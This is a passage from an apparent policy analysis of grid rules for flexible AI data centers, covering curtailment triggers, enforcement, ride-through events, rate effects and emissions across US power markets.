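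No operator's count is available of the hours when prices exceed the $200 trigger in New York or the $100 trigger in MISO. Average prices in both regions are well below the triggers, so these hours should be a small minority. A reasonable guess is tens of hours in a mild year and perhaps a few hundred in a year with severe weather or expensive gas. MISO's trigger is more likely to cause trouble, because prices can pass $100 on an ordinary summer evening when solar output falls and demand is still high.

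The $25 trigger in SPP is very different because it is at or below the average wholesale price there, which has been roughly $25 to $35 in recent years. It would have applied in at least a third of all hours, or around 3,000 hours a year. Pausing computing for that long would cost about $9 million per megawatt, half of the annual rent. No battery could cover those hours either, since there would often be too few cheap hours between the expensive ones to recharge.

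| Hours of full curtailment a year | Share of the year | Lost computing per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (the earlier example) | 0.6% | $150,000 |
| 88 (New England's $250 trigger) | 1% | $264,000 |
| 263 (a bad year at a higher-priced trigger) | 3% | $789,000 |
| 3,000 (SPP, if $25 is the whole local price) | 34% | $9 million |

If the rule has been reported correctly and means what it appears to mean, a data center in SPP would need its own power plant for much of the year. That would suit a developer who already plans to build one and wants cheap wind power from the grid when it is plentiful, but not a site that relies on Conductor or batteries. If the plant burned gas, neighbors would also be exposed to exhaust for many more hours.

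This reading may be wrong. Howland writes that SPP cuts its conditional service when the grid is tight, and the grid is not tight for as much as a third of the year. The $25 could refer only to the part of the price that comes from congested lines, which is often near zero. It could also apply to the service SPP was developing for price-responsive loads, whose customers presumably expect to run mainly when power is cheap. Gayed does not settle the question. Until SPP's terms are clear, the figure is a reason not to assume that non-firm service is cut only in rare hours.

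Past prices are an imperfect guide to future curtailment under any of the triggers. They overstate it when a small cut is enough to bring the price back down. But they understate it if many data centers connect on non-firm terms, because the added demand pushes the price toward the trigger more often. Expensive gas would also make curtailment more frequent, since the triggers are fixed dollar amounts. The price at a site behind a congested line could also exceed $250 far more often than the price for the region as a whole.

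PJM's uncertainty is different because its reported trigger is an instruction from the operator. The service has not started, so a developer has no past instructions to count. The developer would have to model the local lines and PJM's supply of power plants, as Brancucci and colleagues did, or ask for a cap on the hours. To respond within the required five minutes, a data center could use batteries or pause training jobs, but it could not wait for running jobs to finish.

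### A faster route for those who bring power plants

Regulators are offering faster connections in exchange for new generation as well as for flexibility, and in several regions the offer for new generation is more definite. MISO's proposed 120-day study is for loads above 200 MW with new generation in the same local zone, which is usually a single state. A data center that promised to cut its demand but brought no power plant would not qualify. SPP has a fast process for power plants that serve a large load nearby, and the plant's output has to match the load's expected demand from hour to hour.

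PJM has a fast track for power plants, which FERC approved in June 2026 and which ends in 2027. It can take up to ten requests a year from projects of at least 250 MW that can operate within three years. PJM expects about ten months between a request and a signed agreement, according to Orrick.

This preference follows from the shortage of generation. ISO Newswire's *Update on ISO-NE compliance with FERC large and co-located loads order* (2026) reports that ISO-NE considers it necessary to require new large loads to bring new generation and to stop buying capacity for them through the regional market. Under the November proposal, a flexible data center could avoid the generation requirement while it stays on interim or non-firm service, but it would have to bring new generation to get firm power.

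ISO-NE plans to file the detailed rules for this in 2027, according to its *Large Loads Integration Key Project*. The rules could face the objection that defeated PJM's plan in October, since both would make new capacity a condition of better service. ISO-NE might avoid that objection by letting customers choose between firm and non-firm service and by leaving more of the decision to the states.

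The competition between the two routes is awkward for AEMA because its members include both power producers, which would gladly build plants for data centers, and companies that sell batteries and software that reduce the need for new plants. A large, well-funded developer may prefer to pay for a power plant and keep its chips running. But turbines are scarce, so the flexible route could still be quicker for many projects.

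### Texas

Texas has gone furthest in letting the grid operator control large loads, but it does not clearly offer them a faster connection in return. FERC's orders do not apply to ERCOT. The main state law is Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. It covers customers of 75 MW or more.

The law requires large loads that connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets ERCOT, the grid operator, cut them off during emergency load shedding. ERCOT can also direct some sites with large backup generators to run them or draw less power from the grid when an emergency is close. These requirements apply to every new large load, so a developer gains no advantage over its competitors by accepting them. The law also provides for voluntary demand response, with at least a day's notice.

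ERCOT has long allowed a customer to register as a "controllable load resource". The customer tells the market how much power it wants at each price, and ERCOT's software sends it a new target for its power use every five minutes. Bitcoin miners were early users because they can switch off quickly and lose money when power is expensive.

A controllable load in Texas can choose the price at which it cuts its demand, unlike loads subject to the fixed triggers used elsewhere. An AI data center could bid $2,000 per MWh for most of its demand, which would let it run in all but the worst hours of a severe shortage, and $100 for the few percent of its computing that can easily wait. The operator would learn what each block of computing is worth, and the data center would never have to stop work worth $2,000 per MWh to save the grid $250.

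A data center with a very high bid may keep running while a local line is overloaded, unless the price at its location rises far enough. To connect the site before an upgrade, planners need to know that it will stop when the line is overloaded. Whether it connects faster therefore depends on how ERCOT studies such loads. If ERCOT's engineers assume that a controllable load will run at full power during the peak, it waits for the same upgrades as any other load.

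Senate Bill 6 may also speed up connections by reducing duplicate requests. Developers have to pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and disclose whether they are pursuing similar requests elsewhere in the state. The Texas queue held about 410 GW in April 2026, so removing duplicate projects could free more of the engineers' time than any rule about flexibility.

### Silicon Valley Power

Silicon Valley Power, the city-owned utility in Santa Clara, California, offers a deal very close to AEMA's. It connects data centers faster if they accept cuts to their power supply and let the utility control the breaker that feeds the site.

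A city-owned utility can put the same terms in the connection study and the power contract more easily than most utilities, because it runs the local wires, supplies the electricity and answers to the city council for its retail rates. Dominion Energy in Virginia, by contrast, would need to go through the state commission for the contract and through PJM and FERC for any non-firm transmission service.

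If the Conductor software fails to reach its target, a utility that controls the breaker can also disconnect the site before a line overloads. The data center's owner has a strong reason to prevent this, since an abrupt disconnection could damage computing jobs that an orderly pause would have saved.

The program is weaker evidence on how well the bargain would work nationally. No figures turned up for how many megawatts have joined, how often the utility has called for cuts, or how much sooner participants connected. Emerald AI, which administers the program, is also one of the idea's main advocates. A report on the city's results would be more useful than another small trial.

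### Objections and the decisions ahead

The most direct public criticism of PJM's plan so far comes from large electricity buyers. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, John Miller (2026), director of transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, argues that the plan would slow both new power plants and customer connections, and the speed of those connections is AEMA's main concern.

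The two sides disagree most about the joint study in PJM's plan. PJM says studying power plants and large loads together removes duplicate work and cuts the process from two years to one. Stricter requirements at the start would also remove speculative projects. But a joint study ties a data center's timetable to the power plants in the same round, and a year is still four times as long as the study in SPP or New England. PJM's approach should help if speculative requests cause most of today's delay, but if the main causes are too few power plants and slow construction, developers will mostly just learn sooner how long they have to wait.

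FERC had not ruled on the filings by early December 2026. RMI gives 15 December as the latest date for comments on the postponed filings, though PJM has asked for a longer period. The operators filed under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, which lets them propose their own rules. FERC can accept a reasonable proposal even if another design might be better, so the rules will probably still differ by region.

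| Date | Expected step |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Latest date for comments on most of the filings |
| Mid-January 2027 | Comments on PJM's plan close, if FERC grants the 60 days PJM requested |
| Mid-March 2027 | PJM's requested deadline for a decision |
| Around March 2027 | New York's operator plans to file further planning and market reforms |
| 1 June 2027 | New England's new application and study process would start |
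| During 2027 | New England plans to file its rules on bringing new capacity |
| Late 2027 | PJM's new process would start |
| 2029 | The first projects would finish PJM's process |

The New York date comes from a July memo by counsel to NEPOOL, the association of participants in New England's power market, and may have changed since. FERC can delay any of these decisions by asking an operator for more information, or reject part of a proposal, as it did in October.

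For a developer, the most important term to settle is the number of hours of curtailment. SPP and New England both offer around seven years of interim service and a 90-day study, but their reported price triggers differ by a factor of ten. A developer who compares only the connection dates could miss that a data center would need a battery in one region and a gas plant in the other.

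## How a promised power cut is measured and enforced

AEMA's fourth premise is that utilities can enforce a promised cut, so planners can safely leave the curtailable megawatts out of peak demand. Sivaram told Harder that only "verifiable and enforceable" cuts should earn a data center a faster or larger connection.

The condition has to be strict because planners build no grid capacity for the megawatts a data center promises to cut. In the earlier example of a 1,000 MW line, the 100 MW data center must drop to 50 MW in the worst hour. If it stays at 100 MW, the line is 5 percent over its limit, and the utility has to disconnect a customer or risk an outage on the line.

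Even a data center that complies with 95 percent of its curtailment calls would fail too often. If it gets four calls a year, about as many as the constrained sites in the six-site PJM study, the chance of at least one failure is 19 percent in a year (1 − 0.95⁴) and 76 percent over seven years of interim service. By comparison, planners commonly aim for a system that runs short of power plants on about one day in ten years.

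When a whole region is short of power plants, the operator can pool many sites and count on less than the total they promise. Ten such sites that promise cuts of 100 MW each would together deliver at least 800 MW about 99 percent of the time, if their failures were independent. But a single local line may depend on one site, leaving the operator no others to pool with it.

### Baselines and ceilings

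A utility can measure a cut against a baseline or a ceiling. A baseline is an estimate of how much power the site would have used if it hadn't been asked to cut, based on similar recent days or on a forecast. The site gets credit for the difference between that estimate and its meter reading. A ceiling is a fixed limit on how much power the site can draw from the grid during the cut, and the utility only has to check that the meter reading stays below it.

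Baselines work poorly for a new data center because its demand changes as servers arrive. Suppose the 500 MW campus from the earlier example, with 300 MW of firm service, is told to cut 200 MW on a July afternoon. In the first case below, the baseline comes from the developer's construction schedule, but the servers are late. In the second, the baseline is an average of recent days, and the campus has just switched on a new building.

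| | Servers are late | New building just opened |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 450 MW | 380 MW |
| Actual draw before the call | 250 MW | 460 MW |
| Draw during the call | 250 MW | 300 MW |
| Real reduction | 0 MW | 160 MW |
| Reduction credited under the baseline | 200 MW | 80 MW |
| Result under a 300 MW ceiling | Complies | Complies |

In the first case, the campus earns full credit without slowing any servers. The operator's forecast for the afternoon probably already includes the 250 MW draw, so the operator was expecting a drop to 50 MW and gets no relief. In the second case, the campus makes a large cut but gets credit for only half of it. A ceiling avoids both errors because planners allowed for 300 MW in the peak hour, and the campus draws no more than that in either case.

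Customers can also manipulate a baseline. In 2013 Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine, settled FERC allegations that it had run its own generator less than usual while the grid operator was setting its baseline. Its normal grid draw then looked like a cut. A data center with generators could do the same, or run extra computing jobs on the days used to set its baseline.

A ceiling on grid draw has a different weakness, because a campus could meet it by taking power that a neighboring plant normally sells to the grid. If the campus took 200 MW this way during a shortage, its grid draw would fall by 200 MW, but so would the grid's supply. This is probably why PJM (2026) argued in an April filing that customers on interim service should not have access to co-located generation while PJM is curtailing them. A battery or generator that planners had not counted as supply doesn't raise this problem.

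PJM's older rules also let some customers subtract on-site generation from their demand, a practice called netting. FERC (2026) found these rules no longer just and reasonable, and Gayed reports that PJM's November plan caps netting at 50 MW. Kahrl and Frick describe the risk of counting only a site's net demand when its own generation might fail, and the cap would limit that risk.

### Meters, control and breakers

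An ordinary billing meter can prove afterward that a data center failed to cut its power as promised, but control room operators need live readings so they can respond in time. The readings also have to cover the whole site. Software that relies on the chips' own sensors, as Emerald AI's did in Phoenix, doesn't measure the power used for cooling.

A utility with a live meter can choose how much control to take. It can send an instruction and leave the site's software to respond, send a signal directly to a battery or the site's control system, or open the breaker that feeds the site. Silicon Valley Power's terms allow it to open the breaker, and Texas law lets ERCOT require this in an emergency.

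Only the breaker works without the customer's cooperation, but it could disconnect all 500 MW of a campus that failed to cut 200 MW. A developer could reduce this risk by putting the curtailable servers on a separate circuit, so that the utility could disconnect them and leave the firm 300 MW running. But the operator would then have to decide in advance which servers may stop, whereas Conductor can choose among jobs at the time of the cut.

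### Deadlines and penalties

PJM proposed services for flexible loads in docket ER27-531. According to Gayed's newsletter, a customer would have five minutes to cut its demand. Failing to follow one instruction would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second failure would end the service. The PJM Inside Lines summary of the filing does not mention the deadline or the penalties, so the newsletter is this report's only source for them.

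Grid operators send power plants new instructions about every five minutes, so a site that can respond within that time can be part of normal operations. In Emerald AI's trials, the Phoenix and Virginia clusters took 15 minutes to ramp down, which would have been too slow, but the London cluster cut its power use by 40 percent in little more than a minute.

The reported suspension would be a strong deterrent. At the chip rents used earlier, a site that ignores a four-hour call to cut 200 MW keeps about $2.4 million of computing. A 120-day suspension that left those 200 MW idle would cost it about $1.7 billion, or 720 times as much. A site with its own generators would lose less because it could keep running. A fine would have to be large to have any effect. Pausing chips costs about $3,000 for each megawatt-hour saved, so paying a penalty of $1,000 per megawatt-hour would be cheaper than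 obeying.

Gayed does not say how large a shortfall counts as a failure, which matters because the penalties are so heavy. A site that delivers 198 MW of a promised 200 MW cut has done nearly everything the grid needed. If PJM treats that as a failure, developers will promise less than they can deliver. If PJM tolerates large shortfalls, planners will have to assume that every site may deliver less than it promised.

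A penalty also comes too late to help during the event. If the site keeps drawing power, the operator first uses its reserves, then calls on other customers who have agreed to cut their use, and finally orders blackouts. Suspending the data center a day later, as PJM does, doesn't help the people who lost power. The threat of a penalty gives the site a reason to comply, and a breaker protects other customers if it doesn't.

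### The record of ordinary demand response

For decades, utilities have paid customers to cut demand, and their experience should give some idea of how far planners can trust a promised cut. The record is mixed, and much of the favorable evidence comes from sellers of demand response. For example, the Advanced Energy Management Alliance claimed in 2014 that demand response had exceeded expectations during a grid emergency in Texas that January.

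During the winter storm of December 2022, demand response delivered well under half of the reduction PJM's operators expected. One reason was that many customers were already using less power than usual just before Christmas, so a customer that had promised to stay below a fixed level could do so without cutting anything.

A ceiling suits non-firm service, because planners count the site at its ceiling and expect no further reduction. As that episode shows, it suits paid demand response less well if the operator expects each call to reduce demand from its current level. An AI data center that runs near full power all year would cause less of a problem than a factory that closes for Christmas, but one that is still filling with servers could cause a large one.

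More recent experience is harder to judge because PJM's (2026) summary lists four pre-emergency and two emergency load-reduction actions in July 2026 but doesn't report how much of the promised reduction customers delivered. That data would help regulators now considering flexible data centers, but it would be an imperfect guide, because many individual failures in a program with thousands of small customers can matter less than one failure at a 500 MW campus.

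### When data centers drop off without warning

An unplanned cut can also endanger the grid. When demand suddenly falls, power plants produce more electricity than customers are using. The surplus speeds up the generators, which raises the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage rises too, and both increases can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect. Ride-through rules are meant to prevent this.

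On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of data center load in Northern Virginia moved to backup power, the largest such event in PJM's history. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, traces it to a conductor that pulled free from its sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because somebody had not tightened the bolts properly. The load moved even though protective equipment worked as intended and isolated the fault within two to three cycles, or about a twentieth of a second.

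Utilities normally try to put a line back in service after a fault, because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear by themselves. This line was broken, so each attempt caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage. The first 2,970 MW of load left the grid after several attempts, 24 seconds after the line first opened. Many backup systems count disturbances and switch the whole site to backup power if several come close together, and the timing suggests that these counters contributed.

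The loss of that load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect, PJM reports. Demand in Dominion's zone fell by about 22 percent. Within 30 seconds, about 3,200 MW more was flowing out of PJM to its neighbors. Frequency reached 60.092 hertz, a small rise on a grid as large as the eastern one, and PJM restored the balance within nine minutes. The data centers reconnected within half an hour.

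Nobody lost power, but PJM's operators took the event seriously because these losses are growing. About 1,500 MW of load disconnected in the same area on 10 July 2024, and a similar amount on 17 February 2025. NERC investigated the 2024 event and found that the customers' own protection systems had disconnected all of that load, according to POWER Magazine's *Ride-Through*. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the July 2026 event that "we feel they are disconnecting too early."

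From the data center's side, the backup systems worked as intended. POWER Magazine describes how a switch moved the servers to batteries in a fraction of a cycle, the generators started, and the computing continued. Each owner had good reason to protect expensive servers, but thousands of owners' systems reacted to the same dip at once.

Flexible data centers could make this problem better or worse. Batteries can carry servers through a dip and then return the load to the grid a moment later. But the batteries and fast switches that make a site flexible also let it disconnect instantly. A planned cut should be gradual. A site that has five minutes to drop 200 MW can do so at 40 MW a minute, which gives power plants time to reduce their output. If a utility instead opens the breakers of several large campuses at once, the sudden drop in load could cause the kind of disturbance the utility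 is trying to prevent.

### The NERC and PJM proposals

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for companies that own or run parts of the grid, but they have not applied to data centers. On 16 July 2026, six days before the Virginia event, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file standards for "computational loads" by the end of the year, along with rules for registering the companies responsible. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent FERC proposals in November.

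NERC's drafts from the summer indicate what its first standards cover. They would register owners and operators of computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. A notice from NERC (2026) lists three new standards:

- CLO-001 covers connection studies and the data for modeling a site.
- CLO-002 covers operating data and communications.
- CLO-003 covers protection systems and the recording of disturbances.

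These would help operators understand how a site is likely to behave and verify what it did. The first set has no minimum ride-through requirement, but NERC expects to add one in 2027.

Rather than wait that long, PJM filed its own ride-through rules on 16 November, separately from its plan for new services. The rules would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more from 16 January 2027 (PJM, 2026). A new site would have to show that it complies before connecting and operating. An existing site would have a year from that date, or from the start of commercial operation if that is later.

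Including existing sites matters because PJM already serves about 10 GW of large computing loads. It forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. If the same share of that combined 40 GW dropped off as in the July event, the loss would be about 15 GW, although a single fault would probably not disturb sites across so wide an area.

PJM has put off setting limits on ramp rates (how fast a site may raise or lower its demand). Egan and Choi (2026) list ramp rates and the return of load after a disturbance among the subjects FERC raised in June. Both matter for curtailment because a few gigawatts of data centers all resuming their demand when a curtailment ends could cause a second problem.

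ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, proposed voltage and frequency ride-through requirements for large electronic loads in November 2025, after a series of sudden load losses that mostly involved cryptocurrency miners, according to conference slides from NERC (2026).

AEMA wants sites and utilities to agree on ride-through terms before connection. David Souder, PJM's head of system operations, also says the requirements have to be in place before the load arrives, so the alliance and the grid operators seem to be close on this. These terms have little to do with faster connection, though, since a firm data center would have to meet the same rules.

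### Would anyone disconnect a large AI site?

A grid operator needs legal authority to order a cut, and PJM has had trouble establishing it. In June 2026, PJM dropped mandatory load reductions from an earlier plan because stakeholders disputed its jurisdiction and a lawsuit could have delayed the rest of the plan (PJM 2026). The American Public Power Association explains that under the August version, PJM would instead have told each utility's zone to cut load in an emergency, in proportion to the new large load there that lacked matching generation. These cuts would have come before PJM called on customers who are paid to reduce demand.

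Howland reported that FERC rejected that plan in October, partly for intruding on state jurisdiction. PJM's November plan has a better legal basis because customers would agree to curtailment when they chose the service, so PJM would be enforcing a contract.

It is uncertain whether officials would use this authority on a very large AI site, and this summer's emergencies did not test this. On 2 July 2026, when PJM appears to have set an all-time demand record, it warned large customers around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's territory that they might have to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes. It never gave the order, according to the regional reliability organization ReliabilityFirst. PJM may not have needed the cut.

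A utility may hesitate to cut a data center's power. Hospitals and banks may depend on computing in the same building, some officials regard AI as a national security asset, and an abrupt disconnection could damage equipment or ruin a long training run. The company may also be the largest taxpayer in the county. A utility that thinks the data center might sue has another reason to call on other customers first.

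In a severe shortage, the alternative to disconnecting a data center is to cut off homes during a heat wave. That would be very hard to defend if a nearby data center had been connected early on the promise that it would cut its power use first. The July event showed that many data centers can leave the grid for half an hour and keep computing, so disconnection is much less drastic for a site with full backup power. A training campus without enough generators would have to stop computing, so disconnecting it would be a harder decision.

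Operators would probably disconnect a site that had signed such a contract, at least if the alternative were a blackout. They seem less likely to end its service permanently after a second failure, because by then the emergency would be over, billions of dollars of chips would be idle, and the owner would be asking for another chance. Planners should therefore rely more on a breaker the utility controls than on the threat of termination.

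## Whether flexible data centers lower bills and satisfy their neighbors

AEMA's fifth premise is that other customers and host communities gain from the bargain, or at least do not lose. Sivaram told Harder that the goal is to turn data centers into "good grid citizens" that communities see as assets. The phrase implies that flexible data centers hold down other people's electricity bills, which depends on costs and on how regulators divide them. It also implies that communities will accept these data centers, which they might not do even if every bill went down.

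### How more sales can lower rates

Much of a utility's spending, such as on lines and substations, doesn't depend on how much power customers use in a given year. If a new customer pays more than the utility spends to serve it, the difference covers part of these fixed costs, and regulators can lower everyone's rates. *The Untapped Grid* (Hledik, Lam and Peters, 2026), a report by the consultancy Brattle Group, gives a simple example in which a utility sells 13 million MWh a year at 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, and new customers add another 5 million MWh.

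| | New customers inflexible | New customers flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and energy for the new customers | $500 million | $350 million |
| Cost of creating spare capacity | None | $30 million |
| Revenue from the new customers | $450 million | $450 million |
| Result | $50 million short | $70 million left over |
| Change in everyone's rate | Up 0.3 cents | Down 0.4 cents |

The new customers pay the same amount in both columns. The $70 million surplus is about 16 percent of their payments, so a flexibility discount of that size would eliminate it.

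Such a discount could arise unintentionally. Utilities often charge for capacity according to how much a customer draws at the peak. A 500 MW campus that drops to 300 MW in the peak hour might pay for only 300 MW of capacity, even though it draws 500 MW for nearly all of the year. That is reasonable if the campus avoided the cost of the other 200 MW, but any part of the saving that goes to the developer can't also go to other customers. AEMA's principle that charges should reflect avoided upgrades has the same effect.

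### Where the 3.4 percent comes from

Sivaram cites Brattle's estimate that "each 10 percent gain in utilization lowers rates by about 3.4 percent." The figure comes from one scenario, in which a hypothetical utility with a peak of 3,000 MW adds 1,000 MW of load, half from large customers such as data centers and half from smaller loads such as electric vehicles.

| | No growth | Growth served by new construction | Growth with higher utilization |
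|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 43% | 44% | 53% |
| Average rate per kilowatt-hour | 14.0 cents | 14.2 cents (up 1.4%) | 13.5 cents (down 3.4%) |
| Utility's yearly earnings | $317 million | $435 million | $390 million |
| Time to connect the new load | Not applicable | 5 to 10 years | 1 to 5 years |

Utilization rises by ten percentage points, from 43 to 53 percent, which is an increase of nearly a quarter. A 10 percent increase would bring it to only about 47 percent. Brattle's own wording is imprecise, so the confusion did not start with Sivaram, but Sivaram added the word "each." It implies that a second gain would lower rates as much as the first, while Hledik and colleagues warn of diminishing returns.

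Data centers also provide only part of the improvement. In the scenario, large customers cut their draw or supply their own power at the peak, so 250 MW of their demand needs no new infrastructure. The utility also pays for 500 MW of batteries, smart thermostats, managed car charging and similar measures, which the report assumes avoid 450 MW of new generating capacity, compared with 250 MW for the large customers. A rough calculation from the utility's costs attributes a little over a third of the total savings to the large customers. On their own, they would roughly cancel the 1.4 percent rate increase.

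Hledik and colleagues call their analysis a proof of concept. Rates still fell when they tested less favorable assumptions, such as doubling the cost of the batteries and thermostats, but none of the seven alternatives removed the large customers' flexibility. In the model, new customers pay rates based on the utility's average costs, although new capacity costs 30 percent more than average. Charging data centers higher rates could therefore prevent some of the increase even if they were not flexible.

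GridLab and the Utilize Coalition commissioned the report. The coalition promotes state bills on grid utilization, according to Latitude Media's *Grid efficiency could save utility customers more than $110 billion*. Digital Today lists Google and Verrus among the coalition's members, and both also belong to AEMA. The earnings row supports the earlier point about utilities' mixed incentives because, even with a bonus for saving money, the utility earns $45 million a year less than it would by building everything.

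### Estimates for PJM and the country

Abraham Silverman of Johns Hopkins University is a more independent supporter, with no role in AEMA. He was general counsel of New Jersey's utility regulator, and his university has published its own analysis of PJM. He told Heatmap News that effective flexibility would save consumers an "enormous" amount, because the hottest and coldest days create the need for another transmission line.

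The six-site PJM study by Brancucci and colleagues found that flexible data centers raised the system's net costs by 96 percent less than the same amount of inflexible load. St. John explains in *PJM needs flexible data centers. Here's a blueprint* that the developers pay for the resources that cover their peak needs, including new power plants and cuts in other customers' electricity use, so those costs do not reach households.

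The follow-up Duke study from February 2026 estimated national savings of $40 billion to $150 billion over ten years in most of its scenarios, according to the American Public Power Association. Scaling up Brattle's example gives $110 billion to $170 billion.

All these savings depend on what flexible data centers are compared with. A 96 percent smaller increase is still a small increase over having no new data centers. Brattle's hypothetical utility is the exception, since its rates fall below their starting point. A regulator who expects the data centers to come anyway should compare flexible ones with inflexible ones, but a town deciding whether to have one will reasonably compare its bills with what it pays now.

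The more hopeful view has some historical support. Hledik and colleagues cite research showing that demand grew and inflation-adjusted rates fell in 24 states between 2019 and 2024. But growing demand may not have caused the lower rates, and most of the recent surge in PJM's capacity costs came after that period.

### Upgrades that other customers pay for

Bills can rise when a utility builds infrastructure for a data center and spreads the cost among its customers. The Union of Concerned Scientists identified 130 transmission projects approved in 2024 in seven PJM states solely to connect private data centers, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Flexibility helps directly if it makes such a project unnecessary, but it helps much less under interim service, because the utility still builds the upgrade.

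A different problem arises when a data center uses less power than expected and other consumers have to make up for its lower payments. Slides from the National Academies describe a utility that expects $100 million in transmission payments but receives so little that other consumers have to cover $90 million. According to the slides, more efficient equipment at the data center would have the same effect. Cutting the data center's billed peak could also shift costs this way, if the utility had already built for its full demand.

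Regulators can address both problems by making the developer pay for upgrades in advance, as MISO's November filing proposes, and by requiring minimum payments, as DTE's contracts with Google do. These protections are as necessary for flexible data centers as for firm ones.

### Capacity and energy prices

A data center that pays for its own upgrades can still raise the market price of power. PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available in a future year and customers offer to cut their use if needed. Everyone who needs capacity pays the resulting price, so one large new customer can raise costs for households that have not changed their use.

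SMNEWSNET's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026) reports that the July 2026 auction bought 138,318 MW for $16.4 billion, or about $325 per MW per day. At that volume, each $10 increase in the daily price per MW costs customers about $505 million a year. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes about $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion to data centers. That is about $94 a year for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, although businesses pay part of it.

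Some forecasts are much higher. *Building Data Centers Without Breaking PJM*, from the environmental group NRDC, estimates $163 billion in additional costs through 2033 and about $70 a month for an average family by 2028. The total would average $27 billion a year over the six years from mid-2027, which is more than the July auction cost. The forecast therefore looks too high so far.

High prices should attract new power plants and eventually bring prices down. But *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, finds that constraints outside the market keep new supply from arriving fast enough. The report cites PJM's forecast that its summer peak demand will rise from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030.

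The market monitor rejects flexibility as a substitute for new plants. It calculated that large data centers that promise to cut back in emergencies but add no generation could raise yearly capacity costs by as much as $5.48 billion, and energy costs by billions more (Bloomberg's *Flexible Power Use by US Data Centers is Fiction, Report Says* (2025)). It called the idea that such loads need no new capacity "a regulatory fiction" and noted that data centers typically require power 99.999 percent of the time (Techstrong IT's *Data centers flexible power plan could cost utility customers billions*).

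That requirement allows only about five minutes without power a year, but it applies to the servers, which can run on batteries and generators when grid power is cut. If the cuts are certain, planners can leave the megawatts to be cut out of the capacity requirement, as ISO-NE proposes, so this demand need not raise the auction price. The monitor's warning applies most to sites with weak commitments or too little backup. The data centers modeled by Brancucci and colleagues avoid most of the problem by buying capacity, which none of AEMA's four principles requires.

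Flexibility has much less effect on energy prices. A data center that accepts 50 hours of curtailment a year still buys power in the other 8,710, and in many of those hours its demand requires more expensive plants to run. In a region whose customers use 100 TWh a year at market prices, an increase of $1 per MWh costs them $100 million a year. New generation that runs all year would help limit the increase, but a four-hour battery would do little.

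### More data centers

Faster connections may also bring more data centers to a region, a form of induced demand. Suppose a region would have connected five 500 MW campuses with firm service, adding 2,500 MW to its peak. If each campus instead takes 300 MW of firm service and accepts curtailment of the other 200 MW, the five add only 1,500 MW. But if the faster route attracts nine of these flexible campuses, they add 2,700 MW to the peak and use 80 percent more energy than the original five.

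AEMA's supporters can reply that a developer who is turned away will build somewhere else, possibly with its own gas plant. The supply of chips and money also limits how many data centers companies can build nationally, whatever the connection rules. This is a fair reply about the national total, but it does not address the effect on customers in the region that attracts the extra campuses. Nobody appears to have measured how many more data centers a faster connection would bring.

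Interim service delays this problem. A region could connect many data centers without raising its peak demand at first, then have to build capacity for all of them when they become firm customers. Regulators could reduce this risk by capping how much load each area accepts on interim terms, or by making customers pay for firm capacity before they switch to firm service.

### Carbon emissions

A data center that shifts work to other hours changes which power plants run. *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (Knittel, Senga and Wang, 2025), an MIT working paper, models this for 2030 in three regions that together have 82 percent of projected US data center demand. Its model finds the cheapest combination of plants to build, retire and run. The paper compares data centers that can move up to a fifth of their load by 1 to 24 hours with data centers that draw constant power all year.

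| Region | Renewable share of generation | Rise in CO2 from data center growth | Largest cost saving from flexibility | Effect of flexibility on CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 54% | 58% | 5% | Down by up to 40% |
| Mid-Atlantic | 22% | 20% | 4% | Up by as much as 3% |
| West | 33% | 24% | 2% | Up by as much as 3% |

In Texas, data centers could shift work to hours when wind and solar power were cheap, so developers built more wind farms, and coal plants closed. In the Mid-Atlantic, flexibility first helped data centers use more solar power, but once they had used what was available, they moved work into hours when coal power was cheap. Some coal plants still closed, but with full flexibility, average coal utilization rose from 50 to 59 percent. When Knittel and colleagues assumed that renewable power cost 30 percent more in Texas, the state's renewable share fell to 21 percent and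 flexibility raised emissions there too, by up to 5 percent.

The model makes shifting far easier than it would be in practice. It assumes that data centers can move work at no cost, with perfect forecasts of demand and weather, and without ever disrupting a job. At the chip rents given earlier, few operators would delay a fifth of their computing every day to save on electricity. The model also sets no limit on how much wind and solar power developers can build by 2030, so the 40 percent reduction in Texas is probably not achievable.

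These results don't apply directly to AEMA's proposal, under which data centers would cut their power use in a small number of hours rather than shift it daily. Cuts in fifty hours a year would do little to help either wind farms or coal plants. Connecting more data centers sooner would have a larger effect on carbon emissions, since data center growth alone raised emissions by 20 to 58 percent in the model. If developers also charge and discharge their batteries every day to earn money, the effects of daily shifting would matter more.

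Knittel told MIT Sloan that flexibility "attracts more coal investment", a stronger claim than the paper's finding. The paper's model did not allow new coal plants, so the increase comes from running existing ones more. He still supports faster connections in exchange for flexibility, while the paper recommends combining flexibility with strong clean-energy policies.

The follow-up Duke study's findings on new construction are more favorable. Flexibility reduced investment in new combined-cycle gas plants, the efficient type that runs for much of the year, by 10 to 50 percent. The two studies are compatible because a region can build fewer gas plants and still burn more coal in its existing plants.

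### Exhaust from backup generators

Diesel generators replacing 200 MW at the 500 MW campus for 50 hours a year would produce 10,000 MWh. Federal standards for the older Tier 2 generators common at data centers allow 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons combined per kilowatt-hour, or about 64 metric tons a year in this case. Newer Tier 4 generators may emit about a tenth as much nitrogen oxide.

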